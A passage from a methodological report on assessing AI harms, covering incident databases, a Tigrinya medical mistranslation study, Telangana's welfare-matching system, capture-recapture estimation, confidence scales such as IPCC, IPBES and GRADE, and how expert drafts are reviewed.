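| Incident databases | The variety of harms that people have reported | Counts follow press coverage and the editors' definitions |
| Court records | What the parties filed and what a judge decided | Most people harmed never sue, and a claim is not a finding |
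| Investigative journalism | How a system failed particular people | Reporters look for failures, and seldom count the cases that went well |
| Public audits | Whether a system met a stated standard, sometimes with an error rate | Auditors choose which systems to examine and may not see the software |
| Fieldwork | How staff and the public actually use a tool | A few sites may be unusual |
| Tests in neglected languages | That a system makes a certain error | Test questions may not resemble real use |

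Only two of the three best-known incident databases collect their own cases. The OECD's monitor gathers them automatically from news reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, relies on people who submit reports and editors who group them into incidents. MIT's tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, so a case that appears in both has one source.

Incident counts also depend on what editors treat as one incident. They may enter a faulty welfare system that harmed thousands of families as one incident and a single embarrassing chatbot reply as another. An assessment that sorts incidents by region should therefore also list the languages that the database's staff or software searched and, where known, the number of people affected. Without this information, governments could learn very little about where AI does more harm by comparing a low count for West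 Africa with a high one for North America.

Counts from narrower searches have the same weakness. The Panel cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. That is about two per country in a year when more than 70 countries held or had scheduled national elections. The count is good evidence that the practice had spread widely, but it would be a poor estimate of how many such fakes existed.

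Court records are more reliable about individual cases. The Panel also cites the American Civil Liberties Union, which has documented at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. In nearly all of them, the person arrested was Black. These are the publicly known cases in a country with many civil rights lawyers. A country with no recorded cases may have more careful police, or people there may be unable to afford a lawsuit.

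Assessors also have to distinguish allegations from findings. In its chapter on child safety, the Panel writes that court cases "allege" that chatbots' poor responses to suicidal users led to deaths. In the executive summary, it writes that flattering chatbots have been "linked to" severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. The deaths are certain, but the courts have to decide what part the chatbots played in them, so the summary should also use "allege".

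Public audits come closest to giving a rate. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by government bodies and found that six did not meet basic requirements. The auditors chose which algorithms to examine, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are faulty, but it does include the number that passed.

Fieldwork can explain failures that a laboratory test would miss. Emma Beede and colleagues watched nurses in Thai clinics use a Google system that detects eye disease in diabetics. The system rejected many photographs because the rooms were too bright, so some patients had to travel to a specialist. The Panel cites this 2020 study to support a sentence about successful screening in India, but an account of the problems in Thailand would have been at least as useful to a health ministry.

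Language tests are the cheapest of these sources and the easiest to repeat, but their results are narrower than summaries suggest. The Panel cites two studies for its claim that models answer less safely in languages with little digital text. *All Languages Matter* by Wenxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four models in ten languages and found more unsafe answers outside English. The other studied translation errors and didn't test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Together they give reason to expect safety problems in other languages, but they don't show how large those problems are in, say, Hausa or Quechua.

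A language test can also make a model look safer than it is. If a tester translates a dangerous question badly, the model may fail to understand it and give a harmless answer. Scorers should therefore count nonsensical answers separately from refusals. Native speakers should judge at least a sample of the answers, because an AI judge may know the language no better than the model it judges.

### Medical mistranslations in Tigrinya

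The Panel's most memorable example of a language failure is a Tigrinya message in which "antibiotics" became "insecticide". The example comes from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The Panel attributes the error to "machine translation" but doesn't name the product or explain that the error happened in a test, so a reader could easily suppose that a hospital had sent the message to a patient.

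Nigatu and colleagues chose Google Translate because the public can use it and earlier research suggested that physicians do. They used it to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half came from World Health Organization information pages and half from notes that a Boston hospital wrote for patients going home. Native speakers on the team rated each translation for accuracy and for the danger it posed, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

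The Panel shortened the example in a way that understates the danger. In the study's full sentence, a patient learns that intravenous antibiotics have helped and that she will go home with oral antibiotics. The Tigrinya translation has "insecticide" both times, so she would be told to swallow insecticide at home. The English sentence isn't a direct quotation from a patient's notes, because the team reworded all its hospital sentences to comply with the data licence.

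The study shows that the software made dangerous errors, but it doesn't document an injured patient. The team used "life-threatening" to rate what could happen if someone followed the translation.

The error arose in translation, since the English was correct and the Tigrinya was wrong, and it recurred in both sets of sentences. The team then tried rewording the English with another AI model, and translating through Arabic, which Google's system had handled much better in a small pilot. Translating through Arabic cut the share of high-risk errors in the Tigrinya hospital notes by 6.8 percentage points. But "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" with every method, which suggests that the system lacked the medical vocabulary, not that the English was ambiguous.

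For an injury to occur, a clinician would still have to use the software without an interpreter, and the patient would have to believe the result and act on it. *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) describes such tools as widespread in healthcare and reports interviews with 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives about how they use them. This makes the first step plausible, but it doesn't show how often clinicians take it with Tigrinya speakers.

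The study's team rated 46.6% of the hospital sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences as inadequate, for the two languages together. These percentages do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose sentences to show a variety of errors. It translated each candidate back into English, measured how much the result differed from the original, and drew sentences from groups with large, medium and small differences. It also selected sentences by how many medical terms they contained. Ordinary hospital notes could have a much lower error rate or, less probably, a higher one.

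*Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a survey of the field, also supports the general finding. It reports that mistranslated and missing words remain common, and that most translation studies trained their software on fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs. Modern translation software usually needs far more.

The Panel's example does illustrate how AI leaves most languages behind, but half the test sentences came from an American emergency department. That half best fits a Tigrinya-speaking immigrant in Boston. Nigatu and colleagues acknowledge that notes from one US hospital may not reflect medical practice where people mostly speak these languages. A study in a clinic in Mekelle or Asmara might find different errors, or find that staff there don't use the software.

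An accurate sentence for the 2027 report would be: "In a test published in 2025, Google Translate repeatedly rendered 'antibiotics' as 'insecticide' in Tigrinya; nobody has measured how often patients receive such translations." Someone should check the translation again before the report is published, because Google may have fixed the error.

### Food cards in Telangana

The harm in Telangana, a state in southern India, happened to identifiable people. India sells subsidised grain to about two thirds of its population, and poor families in the state need a food security card to buy it. In 2016 Telangana began checking eligibility with Samagra Vedika, a system from Posidex Technologies that combines records from up to 30 government databases.

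The databases have no reliable common identifier, and officials spell names and addresses in many ways. Amnesty International (2024) explains that software of this type handles the problem by cleaning the records, discarding pairs that clearly don't match, using machine learning to score how similar the remaining pairs are, and grouping those it classifies as belonging to one person. A looser matching standard catches more fraud but also wrongly links more people to property that belongs to someone else.

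Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her food subsidy because an algorithm matched her husband to the wrong man, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The system matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and car owners don't qualify. With help from a local charity, Bee traced the car's real owner. Officials then agreed that the system was wrong, but turned her down because they said the family earned too much. The reporters found that it didn't. Subsidised rice cost one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 in the market.

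The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families in a court petition and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all three. In November 2023 the state's High Court found two women eligible for food, according to The Reporters' Collective, whose journalists worked on the investigation. But the women had to wait for the state to issue new cards. An assessor can treat the harm to these families as established.

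The system was an essential cause of the false car record in Bee's case, but it was not the only cause of her loss. Officials had to consult it, but they could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. They didn't visit her home, and after admitting the mistake they found another reason to refuse her. An assessment that blamed only the software would miss the officials' role, which the state could correct most easily.

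It is much less certain how many of the cancellations the system caused. The reporters count more than 1.86 million cards cancelled between 2014 and 2019, but the state didn't introduce Samagra Vedika until 2016. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cards it had cancelled, about 1.9 million according to the petition, after hearing that the holders had had no chance to object. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that these cancellations followed a 2016 notification from the central government. According to The News Minute, the petitioner's lawyer contended that they resulted from a computer algorithm, including wrong entries of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. The court's order is strong evidence that the safeguard was missing, but it doesn't establish how many cancellations the algorithm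 caused.

Under the court-ordered check, the state had received 491,899 applications by July 2022 and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The reporters concluded that the state had wrongly rejected "at least 7.5 percent" of the cards, but the figure doesn't support "at least". Only about a quarter of the people who lost cards had applied, and those who applied may have had better claims than the rest. If so, the rate for everyone would be lower.

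The true figure could also be higher. Some eligible families had presumably died out, moved away or never heard of the check. Officials who trusted the system may have refused valid claims again. But an approval in 2022 might mean only that a family had become poorer since it lost the card, which would make the true figure lower.

An assessor can still set some bounds on the number of wrongful cancellations. The 15,471 approvals, or 0.8% of 1.9 million cards, are a fair minimum if the state had cancelled each of those cards wrongly. If 7.5% held for all 1.9 million, the number would be about 143,000. Both figures cover cancellations from every cause, including some in which Samagra Vedika may have played no part. The state claimed that the system assigned a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 7.5% because it covers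 only one type of error.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in the state's IT department, told the reporters that the old in-person checks had been opaque and led to corruption. His point is serious because people wrongly lost benefits before the algorithm too. Finding out whether Samagra Vedika made things worse would require comparing wrongful exclusions under both systems, which the published evidence doesn't allow. Ranjan also said that departments had tested the system on samples and found very high accuracy. The state has not published the data needed to check this, and it refused to release the source code because of the company's rights over it.

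Amnesty International tried to audit the software but couldn't get access. Its report relies on the Al Jazeera investigation for what happened to families, and the reporters drew on the petition and on the charity that had helped Bee. An assessor who cited all of them as separate confirmations would count much of the same evidence several times. The court-ordered check is more independent, because the state's own officials made the decisions and had little reason to exaggerate the errors.

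The case is so well documented partly because India has a right-to-information law, active courts and reporters who specialise in the subject. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) covers several other systems, including a family database in Haryana that marked living people as dead. A country with similar software and a weaker press might have produced no evidence. Even with this documentation, two rights groups were still asking Telangana in July 2026 to carry out the Supreme Court's order, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026). The state was also planning a wider profiling system that would remove what it called the "human interface" from welfare.

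### Estimating what nobody recorded

If two databases cover the same kind of incident, an assessor can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose that one database lists 120 incidents and another lists 80, with 24 in common. The first database therefore contains 30% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400. The two databases together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, which leaves 224 that neither recorded. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of very roughly 280 to 500.

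The bigger problem is that the method assumes the databases find incidents independently. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, English-language news covered only 400 of them, and both databases searched only that news. If the first found 30% of the covered incidents and the second found 20%, independently of each other, they would list 120 and 80, with 24 in common, as before. The estimate of 400 would be right for the covered incidents but would miss the other 600.

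Errors in matching raise the estimate instead. If the two teams spell a name differently and recognise only 16 of the 24 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 600. If one database copies from another, as MIT's tracker does from the AI Incident Database, the overlap can't be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Comparing an English-language database with one that local reporters compile in Hindi or Swahili would be much more informative, even if the second list were short.

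A database can easily contain no incidents from a country where many occurred. Suppose that 50 incidents occur in a country and each independently has a 2% chance of being recorded. The chance that none is recorded is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

If each incident had a 10% chance of being recorded, the chance that 50 incidents would all go unrecorded would be about 0.5%, and the empty database would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 50. If the chance of being recorded were 2%, it would take about 150 incidents to bring the chance that all went unrecorded down to 5%. The assessor could then reasonably doubt that there had been more than 150, but could not conclude that there had been none.

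Real incidents also tend to go unrecorded together. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody searches in the country's main language, in which case no incident is recorded, and that otherwise each incident has a 4% chance of being recorded. The average chance is still 2%, but the chance that none of 50 incidents is recorded rises from 36% to about 56%.

Nobody knows the recording rate, but an assessor can roughly estimate it by taking harms from another source and checking how many appear in the database. If a court file names 40 people whom a system harmed and the database includes one of them, the rate for such cases is around 2.5%. It would probably be lower for people whose cases never reached court.

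### Reporting one case and reporting silence

One well-documented case can establish that a harm occurs, but not how often. It can also refute a claim that the harm never occurs. Bee's case would disprove the state's past assurance that the system "never misses the right match", but it can't show that the same thing happens in another country with different software and rules. Ten cases that one charity collected have the same limits, because the charity was looking for people with that problem.

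An assessor should therefore give the frequency, or say that it is unknown, in the same sentence as the case. For Telangana, the summary could read: "A record-matching system in Telangana wrongly denied subsidised food to an unknown number of poor families. A court-ordered review approved 15,471 of the first 205,734 applications, but it is not known how many of those exclusions the system caused."

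Silence needs wording just as exact. The first example in the table is invented.

| Reason for the silence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Researchers looked and found nothing | "Native speakers checked 600 randomly chosen hospital translations and found no dangerous errors, so the rate is probably below 0.5%." |
| Nobody seems to have looked | "A search in English, French and Amharic found no study of this use in Ethiopia." |
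| Somebody has looked but has not published | "Telangana's government says its departments found the system highly accurate. It has not released the results." |

The second wording is honest only if the authors searched in those languages and keep a record of the search terms. The 0.5% in the first wording comes from the rule of thumb that if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*.

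Maps need the same care, because readers tend to take a blank country for a safe one. The Panel maps how much AI data and how many models exist in each country's languages, and colours a country grey where there are "no data". According to the caption, grey also covers countries for which no datasets or models are available. A minister whose country is grey can't tell whether the count was zero or was never done. For 2027 the Panel should use a different colour for each case.

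## Rating confidence when the sources are few and unlike

A finding may rest on a randomized trial, a company's tests or the accounts of a few content moderators, and readers need to know how well the evidence supports it. Phrases such as "growing evidence" don't help much because each author uses them differently. Climate, biodiversity and medical assessors instead attach confidence ratings to their findings, using fixed phrases with published definitions. But the same evidence can get quite different ratings under their different systems, especially when there isn't much of it.

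### The IPCC's grid and its likelihood scale

The IPCC's present system comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Author teams judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for choosing the level, and two teams may reasonably give the same pair of ratings different levels.

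Authors assign no confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, and report just those two terms instead. They do the same when no one can measure the thing in question or its causes are poorly understood.

A separate scale covers probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
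| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. A statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a theory that she thinks is probably true. Authors normally use the likelihood terms only when they have at least high confidence in the analysis behind the number. They are not allowed to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

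Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to explain each rating in the chapter, in what they call a traceable account. They suggest that each author write down a rating before the team discusses it, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it.

### The four IPBES terms

IPBES uses a simpler grid:

| | Little evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
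| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

A finding is "well established" if a comprehensive synthesis supports it or several independent studies agree. The evidence can include grey literature, and the agreement has to extend beyond the author team to the data, the literature and other experts.

The IPBES guide tells authors to avoid the terms "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible by rewording findings around what is known. This can usefully separate a solid claim from a doubtful one, but it would be risky in an AI assessment. Few findings about the newest models are well established, and an assessment that reported only those would leave out much of what governments most want to know.

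### GRADE and GRADE-CERQual

Medical reviewers use GRADE, the scale that public health assessors share, to rate the evidence on a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies have weaknesses in design or conduct.
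- **Inconsistency:** their results differ without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatment or outcome studied differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the numbers are too small to exclude a very different answer.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or sponsors have probably held back some results.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

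GRADE-CERQual is a similar method for interviews and fieldwork. Reviewers use it to rate how well a finding represents what people experience or do, not the size of an effect. Each finding starts at high confidence. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies had weak methods, if the data don't fit the finding well, if the data are too few or not detailed enough, or if they come from a different setting. A finding from the study of nurses using Google's eye-disease system in Thailand would get a lower rating if an assessor used it to describe clinics in India, because the setting differs.

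The table compares how the four systems treat some awkward kinds of evidence.

| System | One strong study | Many weak studies | Knowledge outside the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Usually limited or medium evidence, because amount counts | More evidence, but robust only if the studies are good and independent | Expert judgement counts as evidence if authors explain it |
| IPBES | At best "established but incomplete", unless the study is itself a synthesis | Could reach "well established" if independent and in agreement, but quality counts too | Authors record where a finding looks different in another knowledge system |
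| GRADE | Can stay at high if large and direct | Stay low, because adding biased studies doesn't remove the bias | Expert opinion helps to interpret evidence but isn't evidence |
| GRADE-CERQual | Often loses certainty because the data cover few people or places | Lose certainty for weak methods or thin data | Counts once researchers have collected and analysed it |

GRADE's treatment of weak studies is the safest for AI, because blog posts, news stories and company announcements can pile up quickly around one original claim. But GRADE would give an assessor little help in weighing the judgement of the Tigrinya speakers, which is the only way to tell whether a translation is wrong. An AI assessment needs one set of terms for all its chapters, and the IPBES terms are short enough for that. Assessors could use GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating, along with CERQual's for fieldwork, and state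 them in the traceable account.

### How readers misread the terms

David Budescu of Fordham University and his colleagues asked about 10,000 people in 24 countries what the IPCC's likelihood terms meant. Only 27% read them as the IPCC intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The figure rose to 40% when people also saw the numbers.

Most mistakes put the terms too close to 50%. "Very likely" means at least 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%, Fordham Now reported. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives 41% as the public's average reading of "very unlikely", which means 10% at most. Someone who reads the terms this way will underestimate a near certainty and think a remote catastrophe almost as likely as not. The participants were members of the public,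 and officials who read assessments for a living may do better. Still, printing the number beside the word takes almost no effort, and it doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

Wording can also affect what people think of scientists and their predictions. A University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents found that certain words the IPCC uses made people think scientists were "divided" or predictions were extreme, according to *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025).

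Confidence levels have a different weakness. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" in brackets after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". This criticism is fair when readers see only the summary, because the reasons for the rating are in a chapter that few will open.

### How authors apply them

Authors have trouble with the terms too. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists working on the IPCC's sixth assessment, asking what range of probabilities each of several pairs of terms conveyed.

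| Pair of terms | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |

The test was strict, since an answer of 60 to 80% for "likely" counted as wrong. The last two rows also pair a likelihood term with medium confidence, which the guidance discourages, though some IPCC reports do it. The scientists gave wider ranges when confidence was only medium, so many of them apparently treated confidence as a margin of error around the probability, which is sensible but isn't how the IPCC defines it.

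Specialists also misstate probability ranges. Kause and colleagues give "very likely" as 66 to 100% in one passage and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 10% in another. A figure in the IPBES guide for authors gives "very unlikely" as more than 10% when it should be less than 10%.

The survey also found that 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" An AI assessment will often face that problem, because so much of its evidence concerns how people and firms behave. It can rate the claim that employment fell in a certain group, but it can't sensibly put a probability on a school of economics being right.

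When the survey paired little evidence with high agreement, 12% of respondents declined to give a confidence level, compared with 3% when it paired robust evidence with high agreement. The rest had to decide how much weight to give agreement when there is little evidence. If only one study exists, "high agreement" can mean only that experts find it convincing.

### What the two AI assessments do

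The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses no fixed scale for confidence in its Preliminary Report. It describes evidence as "growing", "mixed", "thin" or "still emerging", and a reader can't tell whether growing evidence is stronger than emerging evidence. It does list seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets, biological misuse and whether governance measures work.

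The Panel shows disagreement best in its chapter on the economy. It reports a survey in which economists' median forecast for annual US productivity growth to 2030 was 1.2%, or about 2% if AI advances rapidly. It adds that most of the disagreement was among experts who assumed the same progress in AI but expected different economic effects. This is more useful to a finance ministry than a bare range, because it shows that better forecasts of the technology wouldn't settle the dispute.

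It is much harder to learn where the Panel's own members disagree. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". Nobody outside the Panel can tell whether one member or fifteen objected to a given sentence.

In the opening pages of the 2026 AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues explain its scope, independence and review process but define no confidence scale. Their executive summary also expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. They write, for instance, that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That is honest, but it covers nearly every possibility without ranking them. They do offer more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

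Both teams would have trouble rating the "agreement" half of a confidence scale. Bommasani argues that AI has no established process for forming scientific consensus on policy questions, as distinct from gathering evidence. An author who wrote "high agreement" might therefore be reporting little more than the mood of a meeting. The UN Panel could reduce this problem by having all 40 members rate the main findings privately before discussing them, and then publishing the spread of ratings in a single line, such as "Thirty-one members rated this well established and nine rated it unresolved."

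### Whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

Bengio and colleagues describe developers' tests that couldn't rule out that AI would help novices make biological weapons. But in a trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025, Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit on core laboratory tasks.

These results can both be true, though they sound like opposites. A company may be unable to rule out that its model helps without having shown that it does, and a trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

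A trial of this size could miss a doubling of the success rate. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the novices were split about evenly into groups of 76, and that 10% of the unaided group and 20% of the group using AI would finish the tasks. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 76), or about 5.7 percentage points. By the usual test, the observed difference has to be about twice that, or 11 points, to count as significant. The true difference is only 10 points, so the trial would miss the doubling more often than it detected it.

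The two kinds of evidence also have different strengths.

| | Companies' tests | The trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Weak: companies test their own products and decide what to publish | Stronger, though an assessor should check who paid for it and supplied the models |
| **Directness** | Mixed: some tests concern weapons more closely, but use questions or stand-in tasks | Mixed: people did real laboratory work, but finishing core tasks isn't making a weapon |
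| **Age** | Can be days old when a model appears | Covers models from mid-2025, which newer ones have replaced |

A single confidence score cannot show both how independent the evidence is and how recent it is. An assessor who cares most about independence will rely on the trial, which covers models that few people still use, while one who wants the latest evidence will rely on the companies' reports, which may have been published selectively.

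Under GRADE, the rating depends on the exact question. If the question is whether mid-2025 models helped novices with those particular tasks, the trial starts at high and loses a level for imprecision, which leaves moderate certainty. If the question is whether today's models help novices do dangerous biology, an assessor would probably take off two more levels for indirectness, because the trial tested different tasks and models. That would leave very low certainty, even though the quality of the trial is the same.

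On the IPCC's grid, the evidence is limited because there are few studies and they measure different things. Agreement depends on how the authors phrase the finding. If they write that AI gives novices substantial help, agreement is low, because Anthropic's uplift study supports that claim and the trial doesn't clearly support it. Limited evidence with low agreement gets no confidence level. If they write that nobody has ruled out such help, agreement is high, because every source is consistent with that. This second finding is true but gives governments almost no information. Authors should therefore decide which claim governments need rated before they rate it.

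The Panel's own sentence on the subject is too firm. In its list of evidence gaps, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that studies show AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, though the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It gives no reference there, and the wording treats the direction of the effect as settled. An assessment could better defend this:

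In a randomized trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Developers who tested models released in 2025 could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. Neither result shows what newer models can do (limited evidence, low agreement).

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a critic could call this too timid. The improvement is a good reason to expect more help from them. But the trial was designed to measure whether better answers lead to better laboratory work, and someone would have to repeat it with current models to find out whether theirs do.

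### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

An assessment has to decide how to interpret conflicting evidence from different places, as with studies of AI and employment. Employment fell 15% in relative terms for young US workers in exposed jobs, while the effects in Denmark were near zero. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took this gap as evidence that institutions matter.

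Disagreement lowers confidence when studies of the same question in similar people get different results that nobody can explain. If researchers measured the same thing in each place, and also measured something about the places that explains why the results differ, the disagreement is evidence about how context affects the result.

Beekeeping is a simple example of the second case. IPBES reported in its pollination assessment that the number of managed honey bee hives had risen globally over five decades but fallen in some European countries and North America. Because a hive is much the same thing everywhere, these declines were exceptions to the global increase and didn't make it less certain.

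The employment figures aren't yet comparable in that way, because the Panel limits only the US one to young workers. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a tenth of the workers in exposed jobs, a 15% fall among them would reduce the total by only 1.5%, assuming nobody else's employment changed. A study of all ages could easily describe that as close to zero. Denmark might then have exactly the same problem as the United States, hidden in an average. (The one-tenth share is invented.)

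A "relative" fall is also easy to misread. If employment in exposed jobs fell by 6.5% while employment in other jobs grew by 10%, the relative fall would be 15%, since 0.935 ÷ 1.10 is 0.85. A minister might wrongly conclude that 15% of young workers in exposed jobs had lost them. A fall in exposed jobs does not prove that AI caused it. The Panel warns that some firms publicly attribute layoffs to AI when the real reasons may be different.

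To find out whether institutions matter, an assessor would first look for Danish results for the same ages, occupations and years. If those were also near zero, institutions would be a plausible explanation, but so would slower adoption, a stronger economy or a different mix of employers. Two countries differ in so many ways that almost any explanation fits. Results from ten countries with different levels of job protection would be far more persuasive.

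The Panel is inconsistent about how much it knows. It draws the conclusion about institutions in one chapter, uses the same two studies in another to describe evidence on productivity as "institution-dependent", and then writes in its list of gaps that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. The last statement is the most defensible. With the IPBES terms, the authors could split the finding into parts and rate each:

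- Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to comparison groups (established but incomplete).
- Danish data show effects of AI on employment, hours and wages close to zero (established but incomplete).
- Differences between the two countries' institutions explain the contrast (inconclusive).

Another author might rate the first two lower, since each rests here on one working paper. But a government could now see that the measurements are better supported than the explanation. The authors would hide two useful results if they rated the whole passage "unresolved", and they would claim a third that nobody has shown if they called it a finding about institutions.

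### Severe risks with thin evidence

Confidence ratings can also do harm. Evidence is scarcest for events that have never happened, so the worst risks tend to get the lowest ratings, and an official may read "low confidence" as "probably won't happen". Authors may also leave such findings out of the summary. In the IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean and ice, low-certainty statements were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summary. IPCC authors have explained in interviews that space is short and that governments may ask why scientists are telling them things they aren't sure of.

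The designers of the scales anticipated some of this. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern" and ask authors to explain why they included them. They also encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with large or irreversible consequences. IPBES warns its authors not to leave out such events for the sake of consensus. But authors working to a deadline can satisfy these instructions with a sentence deep in a chapter.

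A low confidence rating means that the authors know little, not that the probability is low. Suppose an event would kill a million people, and experts can only say that its probability is between 0.01% and 10%. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the toll, then ranges from 100 to 100,000. A government might ignore the lower figure and spend heavily to prevent the higher one. An assessment that reports only "low confidence" gives the government neither figure.

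The remedy is to report severity separately. For biological misuse, an entry in the summary might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How bad could it be? | A successful release of a transmissible agent could kill people in many countries (well established from natural pandemics) |
| Does AI make it more likely? | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| How probable is it? | The authors can't give a defensible figure |
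| What would change the rating? | A trial with current models and more demanding tasks |

Bengio and colleagues make a start by writing that some emerging risks are uncertain but could be severe. They say this once, about the risks in general, and a statement like this would be more useful in the discussion of each risk.

A sceptic will object that this favours anyone with a vivid imagination, since describing a catastrophe takes no evidence, and readers who see it labelled "severe" in a table may forget the rest of the entry. The concern is reasonable, particularly for AI. Critics of the UN Panel already complain that it covers catastrophic risks more fully than everyday harms, so catastrophic risks may get too much attention rather than too little.

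Severity therefore needs evidence of its own. The IPCC's guidance usefully tells authors to rate findings separately when one depends on another. For a biological attack, a model has to give correct help, a novice has to carry out the work, the biological agent has to function and somebody has to release it. History supports the claim that a pandemic can kill millions, but the evidence that AI would get a novice that far is thin. Experts dispute even the severity of a lasting loss of human control over AI, and there is no past case to consult. The authors should give that judgement a low confidence rating too, however large the imagined harm.

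Assessors should also count how many people a harm reaches. Many families in Telangana have already had their food cards wrongly cancelled. Each cancellation is a small harm next to a pandemic, but a severity column that recorded only the worst imaginable case would leave these families out. The summary could include any risk that is either severe or widespread, whatever its confidence rating, provided the assessors state the weakest step in the argument as prominently as the harm.

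## Reviewing drafts, publishing fast and correcting mistakes

Authors who have worked on a draft for months tend to read what they meant to write, so someone else has to check whether the evidence supports the findings and their confidence ratings. The IPCC and IPBES ask both outside experts and governments to do this, which takes years. The AI bodies publish much faster and have had to skip some of the checking.

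### Review at the IPCC and IPBES

An IPCC draft goes through these stages:

1. **Expert review.** The authors release a first draft. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register and comment.
2. **Joint review.** Experts and governments comment on a second draft, which now includes a summary for policymakers.
3. **Final government comments.** Governments comment in writing on the revised summary.
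4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary line by line and accept the chapters behind it as a whole.

Each chapter also has at least two review editors, who don't write any of it. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise on disputes and report in writing to the working group's leaders. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies. IPBES follows much the same sequence and holds its dialogue workshops with communities in parallel.

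The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science shows the scale of this work.

| Round | Comments |
|---|---|
| First draft, from experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft, from experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft of the summary, from governments | 3,158 |
| Total | 78,007 |

The review comments came to about 390 for each of the roughly 200 people who led the writing. At ten minutes per comment, each person would have spent about 65 hours on replies.

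A large number of comments doesn't guarantee a careful response, as the glacier error showed. Open registration can also lead to leaks. In December 2012, a blogger who had registered as a reviewer posted a draft of the next physical science volume online, months before the authors had finished it. But published replies give authors a good reason to take comments seriously, because reviewers can show everyone when their comments were brushed off.

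### Line-by-line approval

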